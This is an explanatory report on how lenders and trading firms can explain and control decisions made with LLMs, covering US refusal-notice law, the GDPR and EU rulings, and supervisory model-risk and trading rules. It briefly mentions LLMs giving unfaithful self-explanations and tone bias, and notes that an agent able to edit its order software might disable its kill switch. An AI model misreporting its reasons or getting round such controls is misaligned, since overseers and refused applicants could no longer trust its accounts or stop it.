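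The systems in Golec and AlabdulJalil's review that feed an LLM's risk indicator to XGBoost have the opposite problem, because the input is named but the formula is unreadable. The return forecasts based on 50 of Gemma's labelled internal features come closer to the bakery example, provided the labels are right.

Even with named inputs and a scorecard, nobody can see how the LLM reached each answer. This matters more for judgments, such as "Is the management weak?", than for facts, such as whether a contract was signed, which a person can check in the file. If the LLM favoured a formal tone, as two versions of Gemma 3 did, the scorecard could list weak management as the reason for a refusal when the real cause was an informal letter.

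The lender can limit the list to questions with checkable answers. It can also compare the LLM's answers with staff answers for a few hundred files, and test whether the LLM's answers change when the file's tone or the owner's name is changed. An LLM that answers each of ten questions correctly 95% of the time gets all ten right in only about 60% of files, if its errors are independent. Applicants could catch some of these errors if the letter listed the answers, since participants in the FCA's experiment were good at spotting wrong data. The bakery's owner would notice if the letter denied that the hotel contract existed, but would find it hard to check a verdict of "weak management".

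## The reasons a lender owes a refused applicant

In the United States and the European Union, a lender that refuses a consumer loan usually has a legal duty to explain why, whether it used a scorecard or an LLM. US law has required lenders to list their main reasons since the 1970s. EU law requires them to explain how an automated decision was made, and the EU's highest court ruled only in 2025 on what that explanation must contain. Neither US nor EU law specifies a method for explaining an LLM's decision, so lenders must judge whether SHAP values, a counterfactual or the LLM's own account would be enough.

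### The US refusal notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and religion. It also requires lenders to send refused applicants an adverse action notice. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. A lender has the same duty when it takes adverse action on an existing account. Businesses with revenues above a million dollars get written reasons only if they ask.

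The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Under Regulation B, a lender cannot simply say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or did not reach the passing score. "Your predicted default risk was 20% and our limit is 15%" is therefore inadequate, although it exactly describes the last step of the LLM refusal in the first section.

The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender must include every principal factor, even one that would puzzle the applicant, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too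 short a period of residence".

If a scoring system and a loan officer both assess an application, the reasons for refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score falls in a grey band between approval and refusal, and an officer then refuses the loan, the notice must give reasons from both stages.

### Two accepted ways to choose the reasons

The commentary accepts two methods for choosing reasons from a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or it can compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The two methods can give different reasons, as the scorecard from the previous section shows. The applicant scored 540 points and needed 555. The averages in this table are invented.

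| | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, narrow passes | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | −40 | +4 | 44 | −28 | 12 |
| Debts | −25 | +6 | 31 | −8 | 17 |
| Loan size | −3 | +1 | 4 | −4 | −1 |
| Income | +8 | 0 | −8 | −3 | −11 |

This applicant's main problem is the missed payment when the lender compares them with all applicants, but the debts when it compares them with those who narrowly passed, many of whom have also missed a payment. Regulation B allows either method. The choice matters little when the lender lists both reasons, but with twenty factors it could determine which four appear in the letter.

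Because a scorecard adds up points, each shortfall is also the Shapley value of that factor against that comparison group. SHAP is therefore a natural extension of the accepted methods to models that have no points. But the commentary accepts another method only if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either accepted method, and a lender with an LLM scorer cannot calculate either one for comparison. The best available evidence is probably a direct test in which the lender changes each listed factor, reruns the model and checks that the predicted risk falls.

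An LLM that scores applicants from a prompt, without using data on past loans, fits the commentary even less well. Regulation B classes every method other than a statistically derived scoring system as "judgmental", which could include such an LLM. Under the commentary, a lender using a judgmental system must give the factors reviewed by "the person making the decision", but here there is no such person. The general duty to describe the factors accurately applies in either case.

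### Credit reports and other records

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds separate duties when a credit report contributes to a refusal. According to the U.S. Code, the lender must disclose any credit score it used and name the agency that supplied the report. It must also tell the applicant that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. The lender lists up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them.

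These key factors explain the agency's score, not the lender's decision, so listing them does not satisfy ECOA. An agency might have lowered the applicant's score mainly for heavy use of credit cards, while the lender's LLM gave the most weight to a missed payment. The letter then needs to list both the agency's key factors and the lender's own reasons for the refusal.

An applicant's rights also depend on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) makes this point about rental histories. If a reporting agency supplied the rental history, the lender must name the agency. If the landlord sent it directly, the applicant only has the right to ask what kind of information it was. An LLM can read documents from different sources in a single prompt, so the lender needs a record of where each one came from.

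### What the CFPB said about complex algorithms

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders still owed applicants specific reasons when their algorithm made these difficult to identify. A lender could not use a complex algorithm if that prevented it from giving accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own model was no defence. In a note, the CFPB added that lenders had to be able to validate post-hoc explanations such as SHAP and LIME, because these approximate the model. It warned that this might be impossible for less interpretable models.

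In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders that they could not simply tick the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in its sample forms. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because it affected income. A lender that cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped would probably have to name the type of shop, since "purchasing history" was too vague.

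The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which advises lawyers on how to keep using them in court.

The withdrawal did not change what lenders owe applicants. The 2023 circular described itself as a general statement of policy imposing no legal requirements. The rules that both circulars quoted remain in ECOA, Regulation B and the commentary, and a lender that cannot identify the reasons for a refusal still breaks them. But there is no longer an official statement that lenders must validate SHAP or LIME, and the examples about professions and shops are now only persuasive arguments.

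### Changes to Regulation B in 2026

The CFPB changed Regulation B itself a year later, in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amends the provisions on disparate impact, on discouraging people from applying, and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It leaves the requirements for refusal notices unchanged.

Disparate impact is a discriminatory effect that the lender did not intend. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, explains that lenders could previously violate ECOA by causing such an effect if they could not justify the practice behind it. The new rule removes this liability. Four organisations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, are challenging the rule in a federal court in Washington, but they did not ask the judge to suspend it in the meantime. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027,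 and the blog expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually.

The change to Regulation B makes an accurate notice less useful to some applicants. Suppose an LLM gives lower scores to applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and the lender truthfully states in its letter that the neighbourhood was a reason for refusal. Before the change, an applicant could have argued that this practice harmed one racial group and had no adequate justification. Now they would need evidence that the lender meant to discriminate.

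Some states are adding duties of their own. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. When AI contributes to a refusal, they must also show the customer all the data the AI used and provide a way to correct errors.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

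Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but people can then ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets them request "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

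Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Its articles don't use the phrase "a right to an explanation", and a similar phrase appears only in Recital 71, which is not binding. Lenders also had a way around Article 22, because a credit agency could argue that it only calculated a score, and the bank could argue that its own staff made the decision.

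The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives the score a determining role in whether to grant credit. This closed a gap in which the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, while the bank would owe one but not know how the agency had calculated the score.

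The same reasoning applies to LLMs that score applicants. A lender cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "refuse" whenever the model estimates a risk above 15%. If an outside firm runs the LLM and sells the scores, that firm probably owes the applicant an explanation too.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In the leading case on what an explanation must contain, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract worth ten euros a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post that quotes the judgment and the Court of Justice's press release, reports that an Austrian court found the company had not given her meaningful information. A Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice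 what the company had to disclose.

On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that the company owed CK an account of its procedure and of the "principles actually applied", clear enough to show her what information about her went into the assessment and what part it played. The explanation must be concise, in plain language, and good enough for the person to challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm or listing every step of the calculation does not meet this standard. The Court suggested it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

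Companies cannot refuse to explain a decision simply because the explanation would reveal a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

For a lender that rents an LLM, the trade-secret ruling may matter less than it seems, because the vendor's secret is the model's weights, and disclosing billions of them would not satisfy the Court. The requirement to explain the principles "actually" applied is harder to meet, because it is difficult to establish which principles an LLM applied even with full access to its weights.

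*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares data laws across countries and concludes that the EU's right to an explanation is now substantive, while India has no such right.

### The consumer credit directive and the AI Act

Article 18(8) of the revised EU Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also ask for human intervention, give their own view and request a review.

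Annex III of the AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Under Article 86, someone adversely affected by a decision that relies on such a system can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its rules on these systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

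These dates may make little difference to refused borrowers. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the credit directive does. His argument is convincing for ordinary consumer loans. But the directive does not cover mortgages, and the GDPR right covers only decisions that count as automated under that regulation. Article 86 might therefore still help someone whose bank refused a mortgage after a loan officer had weighed an LLM's score against other evidence.

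### One refusal and three explanations

The invented applicant from the first section had debts at 38% of income and a predicted default risk of 0.20, against a cut-off of 0.15. The lender could explain the refusal in three ways:

- **An attribution list.** Compared with a baseline risk of 0.06, the missed payment added 0.07, the debts 0.05 and the purpose of the loan 0.03, while income took off 0.01.
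- **A counterfactual.** The model would have approved the loan if debts had been 30% of income.
- **A self-explanation.** The LLM writes that the debts are too high and that the missed payment suggests difficulty with repayments.

The table gives the likely verdict on each, based on the wording of the rules. Courts may decide differently.

| | Attribution list | Counterfactual | Self-explanation |
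|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Yes, if validated | Not alone | Only if tests confirm it |
| GDPR after Dun & Bradstreet | In part | In part | Only if tests confirm it |
| Consumer credit directive | In part | In part | Only if tests confirm it |

The attribution list suits Regulation B best because it ranks the factors that the model used. The lender would drop income, which lowered the risk, and put the other three factors into words. It would also have to check those three, for example by removing the purpose of the loan from the application. If the risk stays at 0.20, SHAP's attribution may be wrong, or the factor's effect may depend on other factors.

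A counterfactual by itself fails this test because it leaves out the missed payment, which was also a principal factor. It does better under the GDPR, since it tells the applicant how a change in their data would have affected the result, but it doesn't tell them which other data the lender used. A lender in the EU would do best to give a plain description of the main factors, followed by one or two counterfactuals that it has run through the model.

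The self-explanation is the easiest to read and happens to name two of the right factors, but nothing in its text shows that they are right. Regulation B requires the lender to give the factors actually scored, and the Court of Justice requires the principles actually applied, so a lender that sent the self-explanation without testing it would be guessing. Once the lender has run the tests, it can write the letter from the results without the self-explanation.

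None of the three describes the lender's procedure. The model has no record of who set the cut-off, whether a loan officer could overrule it or how the applicant can get a review, so the lender has to add this information.

Some LLM refusals may have no reason that a lender could lawfully give. If the order of the lines in the prompt decided the outcome, citing only the applicant's debts would be inaccurate, and the lender couldn't cite the order because it isn't a fact about the applicant. The reasoning of the 2022 circular implies that the lender should not have used the model for this decision.

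### Accurate reasons that mislead

A letter can describe the model correctly and still give the applicant the wrong idea about the decision. Suppose the lender lowered its cut-off from 0.25 to 0.15 last week to reduce its lending. The applicant's risk of 0.20 would have been low enough before the change. A letter that lists the missed payment and the debts accurately explains why the model predicted 0.20, but the new cut-off changed the outcome. Regulation B does not accept "internal standards" as a reason. An applicant who reads the letter will probably think their finances have got worse.

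Because lenders need not explain how a factor counted, a refusal letter can also mislead the applicant about what to change. Gemma 2 9B's estimate of the chance of repayment appeared to rise with debts, so a model like it could refuse someone partly because their debts were low. A letter that gave "debts in relation to income" as a reason would name a factor that the model scored, but almost every reader would conclude that they owed too much. If they then paid off their debts, they could make another refusal more likely. A lender can find the direction by changing the debts and rerunning the model, and can state it in the letter with one extra word.

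The reasons can also accurately reflect a credit file that contains an error. If the file lists somebody else's missed payment, an attribution list would at least include it. A counterfactual explanation limited to changes the applicant can make would leave it out and give reducing their debts as the remedy. That would work, but the applicant might spend a year doing it when a phone call to the credit agency would have been enough.

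### The dispute over contesting decisions

Several papers from 2026 argue that explanations of this kind satisfy the law without helping people challenge mistakes. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction". In his view, applicants receive either too little, such as a notice that the lender used AI, or too much, such as formulas and weights with no link to their situation. He wants the right to an explanation to include a justification, meaning reasons why the decision was acceptable under legal and social norms.

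A justification would give applicants something to challenge. If a bank states that it refuses loans to people whose debts exceed 35% of income, an applicant can check the figure and question the rule. But a bank can write a good justification for a decision that its model made on other grounds. The refusal letter would then be more plausible without describing the model's reasons any more accurately. Górski avoids part of this problem by asking for a justification in addition to a technical explanation, though the lender would still have to show that the two agree.

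*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects on more technical grounds that someone who challenges a SHAP or LIME explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself. Like Rudin's similar argument, this is a fair criticism of LIME but a weaker one of counterfactuals. The paper also argues that legal rights to an explanation are weak because they do not require explanations to be faithful. Regulation B and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment both seem to require this, although an applicant who sees only the letter cannot check whether its explanation is faithful.

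The most precise version of the criticism is in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, by Freiesleben, Meding and König. They separate recourse, where the applicant accepts the decision and wants to know what to change, from contesting, where the applicant believes that the decision is wrong. In terms of default risk, a lender with cut-off $\tau$ wants to refuse people when

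$$p(x) > \tau \quad\text{but actually refuses them when}\quad \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

Here $p(x)$ is the true risk for someone with features $x$, $\hat{p}$ is the model's estimate and $\tilde{x}$ is the data on file. Counterfactuals and LIME can show that $\hat{p}$ behaves oddly for inputs similar to the applicant's, but they can't show that its estimate for this applicant is wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards:

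- **Incorrect data.** The file shows a missed payment that never happened, and the risk falls below the cut-off without it.
- **Conflicting models.** Other models that fit the data equally well, and that the lender had no reason to reject, would have approved the loan.
- **Neglected evidence.** The applicant has a fact that the model never considered, such as savings large enough to repay the whole loan.

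They argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to this evidence. The case is clearest for incorrect data, since people can ask to see their data and have errors corrected. Evidence from conflicting models is harder to obtain because only the lender can produce it, by retraining its model or, with an LLM, by rewording the prompt. It is also less decisive than the other two. Close to the cut-off, some equally good model will nearly always disagree, so a lender that reversed every such refusal would in effect raise its cut-off. It might reasonably send those cases to a loan officer instead.

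Other researchers think that better use of existing methods would answer much of the criticism. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) agrees that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, but attributes this to how lenders use them now and proposes a modified approach. One simple change would be to run a separate counterfactual search for contesting decisions. This search would include past defaults and missed payments, which an applicant cannot change but may be able to dispute.

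*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match the Act's explanation duties, which a legal expert sorted by who receives the explanation and what it covers. The ranking could help a lender choose a method. But it measures potential compliance, and the critics complain that a compliant explanation may be of no use to the person who receives it.

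The critics are probably right that applicants need more than an account of the model, but lenders can still provide one. In the FCA's experiment, people who saw the exact rule were worse at noticing flawed logic. This suggests that a copy of the data, which Colorado will require, helps expose errors more than a fuller description of the algorithm does. Evidence missing from the file, such as the applicant's savings, won't appear in any explanation of the model. The applicant's best chance of having it considered is a review by a person with the authority to take it into account.

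## What supervisors require of banks and trading firms

A supervisor wants to know whether a bank understands and controls the model that makes thousands of credit decisions, whereas a refused applicant wants the reasons for one. Banks demonstrate their understanding and control through model risk management, a routine for finding where their models could be wrong and limiting the damage. Only some steps in this routine involve explaining a model's decisions.

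### From inventory to limits on use

A bank that wants to score loan applications with a rented LLM first adds the model to its inventory, a register of every model in use with details such as its purpose, owner and known weaknesses. A scorecard needs one entry, but an LLM's decisions can change with a new prompt template or a new version from the vendor, so the bank should record each combination of template and version separately. An employee who pastes a loan file into a chatbot is also using a model, which the register may not list.

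People who did not build the model then validate it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal bank regulators, describes "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to force changes. Validators compare the model's outputs with real outcomes and assess its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data make sense.

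Explanation matters most for assessing a model's conceptual soundness. A validator can read a scorecard's points table and ask why a band of borrowers with more debt gets a better score. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance accepts interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models as more practical. A bank could therefore show that its model ranks borrowers much as an interpretable model does, instead of using SHAP.

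The guidance acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but it still describes sound practice as understanding a vendor model's design and development data. A bank cannot fully do this if an LLM's maker discloses little about its training text. Comparing outputs with outcomes is also less reliable than usual, because the LLM may have memorized what happened to well-known companies in the test data.

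The bank then monitors the model in use. Loans can take a year or more to default, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model. Default rates are also noisy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6%, a bank needs about 8,000 loans from before the change and 8,000 from after it. A quicker check is to store 500 past applications, rerun them every night and count the decisions that change. The bank can then find out within a day that the model has changed, though not whether the new decisions are better.

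Finally, the bank limits what the model may do. It might let the LLM score only loans below $20,000, or only advise a loan officer. Under the guidance, a bank that urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete should also limit its use and monitor it more closely. Limits are hard to enforce on an LLM because it will attempt almost any task. Staff allowed to use it to summarise loan files can start asking it whether to approve the loan, without anyone installing anything new.

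### US guidance that leaves out LLMs

The April 2026 guidance replaced a framework from 2011. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also rescinded the 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. They expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

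A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance covers a scorecard or a set of boosted trees, but not a generative LLM that scores the same applicants. It probably covers FinBERT, which classifies financial text but does not generate it. If an LLM reads a borrower's letter and passes a risk indicator to XGBoost, the guidance covers XGBoost. A validator has good reason to test the LLM's answers too, because the quality of a model's inputs is part of its risk.

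For tools outside the guidance, the agencies tell banks to rely on their own risk management and governance. The agencies also plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the exclusion reversed, arguing that it leaves banks without rules for their riskiest and least understood systems. The agencies have a point that a detailed rule for LLMs would soon be out of date. But this guidance contains general principles and no enforceable standards, so extending it to LLMs would have constrained banks very little.

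Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, writes that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI, including its use in lending, in every routine examination, but have not required specific practices. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) reports that lawyers expect mortgage brokers to face similar questions. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

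It is less certain what examiners can do about a poor answer. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes new standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation. Examiners will probably see a missing explanation as a documentation problem until it causes a loss.

### The OCC's framework and its critics

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence" (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). The term comes from an executive order and covers everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary LLMs. The framework lists credit decisions and market activities among the uses that examiners may review (OCC, 2026).

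The OCC bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Explainability is one of several factors in the risk rating of each use, along with the effect on customers, the system's autonomy and whether the bank can reverse its decisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank could presumably make up for a model's opacity by giving the model less autonomy.

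Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank can learn from the framework what an examiner may ask, but not which answer would be good enough.

Better Markets objects that the OCC's AI framework for banks doesn't address the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) quotes Evan LeFlore, the group's AI director, who asks how a bank that can't explain a refusal can call its processes credible. The criticism is slightly too broad. Morrison Foerster's summary of the framework includes a warning that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain and a reminder that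 banks' legal obligations have not changed. But the framework leaves open the harder question of how a bank should show that its stated reasons are accurate.

Phillip Basil, also of Better Markets, adds that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk category. The text gives some support to both criticisms. It suggests that the board "may" name accountable executives, which is weaker than saying the board is responsible. It also suggests that the board may set a risk appetite for AI, even though its earlier guidance to examiners is that AI is not a separate risk category and needs no separate risk appetite.

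Officials at the Federal Reserve differ in emphasis too. In July 2026 Michelle Bowman, its top bank regulator, said that AI could expand access to credit and that banks should decide for themselves how best to use it (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman*). In November Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, PYMNTS reports. Both could be right about the same data, since a rental history may help someone with no credit cards get a first loan but may also lower the scores of a group that moves house more often. A refusal letter that names rental history would be accurate either way, so the bank has to compare outcomes across groups to find out whether the data puts one at a disadvantage.

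### Canada, Britain and the Bank for International Settlements

In contrast to the US exclusion, Canada's Guideline E-23 expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. The guideline will require all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, to rate each model's risk and match their controls to the rating. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version in September 2025, but it doesn't take effect until 1 May 2027, so Canadian banks are still preparing for it in late 2026.

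In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model-risk principles, known as SS1/23, have applied since May 2024 to banks permitted to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. A named senior manager must take responsibility for the whole framework.

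The British definition of a model accepts qualitative inputs and outputs, so it can include an LLM that reads a letter and writes a recommendation. The US definition requires a quantitative estimate, and the footnote separately excludes generative AI. In Britain, banks may also consider how interpretable and explainable a model is when they rate its complexity. As in the OCC's framework, opacity is a reason for more scrutiny but does not rule a model out.

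The most direct official discussion of the problem comes from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. In *Managing Explanations* (2025), Fernando Pérez-Cruz, Jermy Prenio and colleagues at the bank's Financial Stability Institute observe that existing model-risk rules often require explainability only implicitly, and that deep learning models and LLMs may be unable to meet them. They consider methods such as SHAP and LIME useful, but too unstable and inaccurate to solve this problem.

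They propose letting banks trade some explainability for better performance, provided the banks assess the risks and manage them with safeguards such as human oversight. They are stricter about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. For these models, supervisors could limit complex AI to certain kinds of exposure, or set a floor for the capital requirement that applies whatever the model's results. A floor is an attractive substitute for explanation because it works even if nobody discovers why the model underestimated a risk.

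### Controls on algorithmic trading

Rules for trading firms rely on such limits much more heavily. The main EU rules are in Article 17 of the MiFID II directive and a detailed regulation known as RTS 6. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange, including orders from clients such as hedge funds. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, adds rules and guidance.

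| | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Required before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm | FINRA guidance recommends it |
| Limits before each order | Price, value, volume and number of messages | Price, size, and the client's credit or the broker's capital |
| Kill switch | Firms must be able to cancel all open orders at once | FINRA guidance recommends a way to disable an algorithm quickly |
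| Records | High-frequency traders keep time-ordered records of every order | Brokers keep records of orders and of their controls |
| Responsible person | Someone chosen by senior management authorises each deployment | The broker's chief executive certifies the controls every year |

EU firms must also watch their trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. When they report a transaction, they identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision.

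None of these rules requires a reason for each trade. A European firm placing GPT-4's bet against Humana after the takeover bid ended could comply by testing the system, capping the order's size, naming the algorithm and recording when the order went out. Its compliance staff need a general understanding of how the algorithm works, and a regulator can ask for a description of the strategy. But the firm would not break any of the rules in the table if GPT-4's explanation about the lost takeover premium were false.

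A failure at Knight Capital, a US broker, shows why regulators concentrate on controls. In late July 2012 Knight began installing new software on its eight servers but missed one, which kept running old code. On 1 August that code sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Any of Knight's engineers could have read this ordinary software, but an adequate limit on the firm's total position would have stopped the orders even if nobody understood the fault.

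The testing rule applies when a firm substantially updates its algorithm, but a vendor can change an LLM without changing its name. The firm's own code then stays the same, and no one may realise that a new test is due. The nightly rerun of stored cases would help with this too, using old headlines instead of loan applications. The kill switch should run on a separate system, since an agent that can edit its own order software might disable the switch by mistake.

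### Who answers when a vendor's model errs

A lender has to correct wrong credit decisions and send accurate notices even when a vendor's LLM caused the errors. Suppose a vendor updates its LLM and the new version starts treating an empty "missed payments" field as a bad sign. If the lender refuses 400 creditworthy applicants before anyone notices, those applicants will deal with the lender, and its supervisor will also question the lender first.

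Regulators consistently hold banks and trading firms responsible for the models and software they get from vendors. US agencies wrote in their 2023 guidance on third parties that outsourcing does not diminish a bank's responsibility. The Prudential Regulation Authority holds boards responsible for model risk even when the model comes from outside, and RTS 6 makes trading firms fully responsible for algorithmic software they buy. The vendor may also have duties, for example under EU data protection law if it sells credit scores, but these do not release the lender from its own.

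Whether the lender can recover its costs depends mainly on the contract. If the lender loses $300 of profit on each of the 400 loans, it loses $120,000 before any legal costs. A contract that caps damages at a year's fees of $60,000 would cover half of that. Insurance may not cover the rest. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies leave significant gaps. Better Markets wants lawmakers to settle who is liable before such systems become entrenched.

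The lender also has to prove that the update caused the refusals, because the vendor can blame the prompt. The clearest proof is to run the 400 applications through both versions, which is possible only if the old one still exists. A lender should therefore log the version and full prompt behind every decision, and negotiate advance notice of updates and continued access to earlier versions, though few lenders have much bargaining power over a leading AI developer. The EU and Britain have given their authorities direct powers over technology providers that they designate as critical to the financial system, but these mainly cover outages and cyberattacks and are little help to someone refused a loan.

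### Whether testing and limits can replace an explanation

Rudin would bar black-box models from some high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. US law already comes close to this for consumer loans, since a lender that cannot identify its reasons for refusing a loan cannot lawfully send the required notice. The opposing view is that supervisors can judge a model by its behaviour. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to check that AI systems operate safely.

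Banning opaque models would do harm if they were better at predicting default than transparent ones. FinRegLab (2026) lists fewer mistaken refusals, and fewer loans to people who cannot repay, among the benefits of machine learning in lending. Those benefits are a good argument for boosted trees but a weak one for LLMs that score ordinary application forms, because the small LLMs that AlMarri and colleagues tested were less accurate than the trees. On present evidence, barring LLMs from that task would do borrowers little harm.

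Testing has limits of its own. If a bank runs $n$ independent tests and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose a bank swaps the names on 3,000 applications and no decision changes. The true rate of changed decisions could still be as high as 0.1%, which would affect 200 people each year at a bank that makes 200,000 decisions annually. This limit assumes that the test applications resemble the real ones and that the model stays the same.

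Monitoring has a more serious limitation in credit, where a bank sees whether the people it approved repay but never learns whether the people it refused would have. A model that wrongly refuses thousands of sound borrowers can therefore have an excellent record on its approved loans. A trading firm, by contrast, can look up what happened to a share it decided not to buy. It also bears much of the loss from its own bad trades, and a position limit caps that loss whatever the cause. A cap on loan size protects a bank in the same way but doesn't help applicants the bank wrongly refused.

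A bank doesn't see whether the applicants its model refuses would have repaid, but it can learn more by approving a small random sample of them. If it refuses 20,000 people a year and approves 1% of them under this scheme, it makes 200 extra loans. With loans of $15,000, a default rate of 20% and a loss of 60% on each default, this costs about $360,000 before counting the interest from borrowers who repay. The bank would learn how often its refusals are mistaken, which it can't learn from any explanation method. It would still need to find accurate reasons for refusing the other 19,800.
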